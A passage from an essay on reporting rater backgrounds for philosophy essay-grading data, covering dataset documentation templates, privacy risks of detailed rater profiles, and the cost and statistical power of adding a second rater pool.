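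Published templates can make reporting easier because they are quick to complete and compare. *Data Cards* (2022) has fields for the type and number of raters, their expertise and training, how organisers selected them, and the average cost of a task. But its options for expertise are "professional", "trained for task" and "no training provided", so twelve metaphysicians and a mixed panel of philosophers would both count as "professional".

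*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) instead sets out questions about each stage of a project, from designing the task to releasing the data. Two of these are whose perspectives the work should include, and whether raters should draw on their own experience or apply somebody else's policy. Answering them would make organisers say what the raters are for, which the shorter form might not do. But the questions take longer to complete, and prose answers are harder to compare across projects.

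Philosophy projects could use the short form for the basic facts, add fields for tradition and languages, and answer the longer template's questions about purpose and selection. A template alone may not be enough. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement after a major group of conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022. Reporting had already been improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

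### Privacy and cost

Detailed profiles can identify raters even without names. Zheng and colleagues, who had three legal experts label Supreme Court opinions, describe each expert without giving a name. They report that two came through the same undergraduate programme at an American law school, while the third studied in China and had systematic training in American jurisprudence. These details are useful because they show how much training the raters shared. But the senior expert's profile gives a type of degree, a rank, a city and two specialisms, which together probably fit only a few people.

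The risk is greater in small traditions. "A Pali-reading philosopher in Chile" might describe only one person, whose harsh grades could cause trouble with colleagues or an employer. Organisers can publish separate totals for country, language and tradition, as in the example above, and combine very small groups, but outsiders then can't reweight the scores by several characteristics at once. Organisers could give approved researchers the full data under an agreement, or let raters choose to be named, as Cooper's colleagues did by putting their initials beside their scores.

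Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards shouldn't push researchers to collect sensitive information when it is unnecessary or unsafe. People running a grading project rarely need to know a philosopher's religion or political views, but they do need to know what the philosopher has studied, which most academics already publish.

Writing the report should take a few hours if organisers record the details as they go. The second pool is the main expense. Suppose two people from the first pool have already compared each of 100 pairs of essays, and two from the second pool now do the same. At 90 minutes per comparison, the new work takes 300 hours. The contractors in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* earned $35 an hour, and at that rate the work would cost $10,500. Philosophers with doctorates would probably expect more.

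A smaller test can still be useful if the pools differ a lot. With 100 independent pairs of raters for each rate instead of 200, the standard error in the earlier example would rise from 4.6 to 6.5 points, and an excess of 15 points would still be more than twice the standard error.
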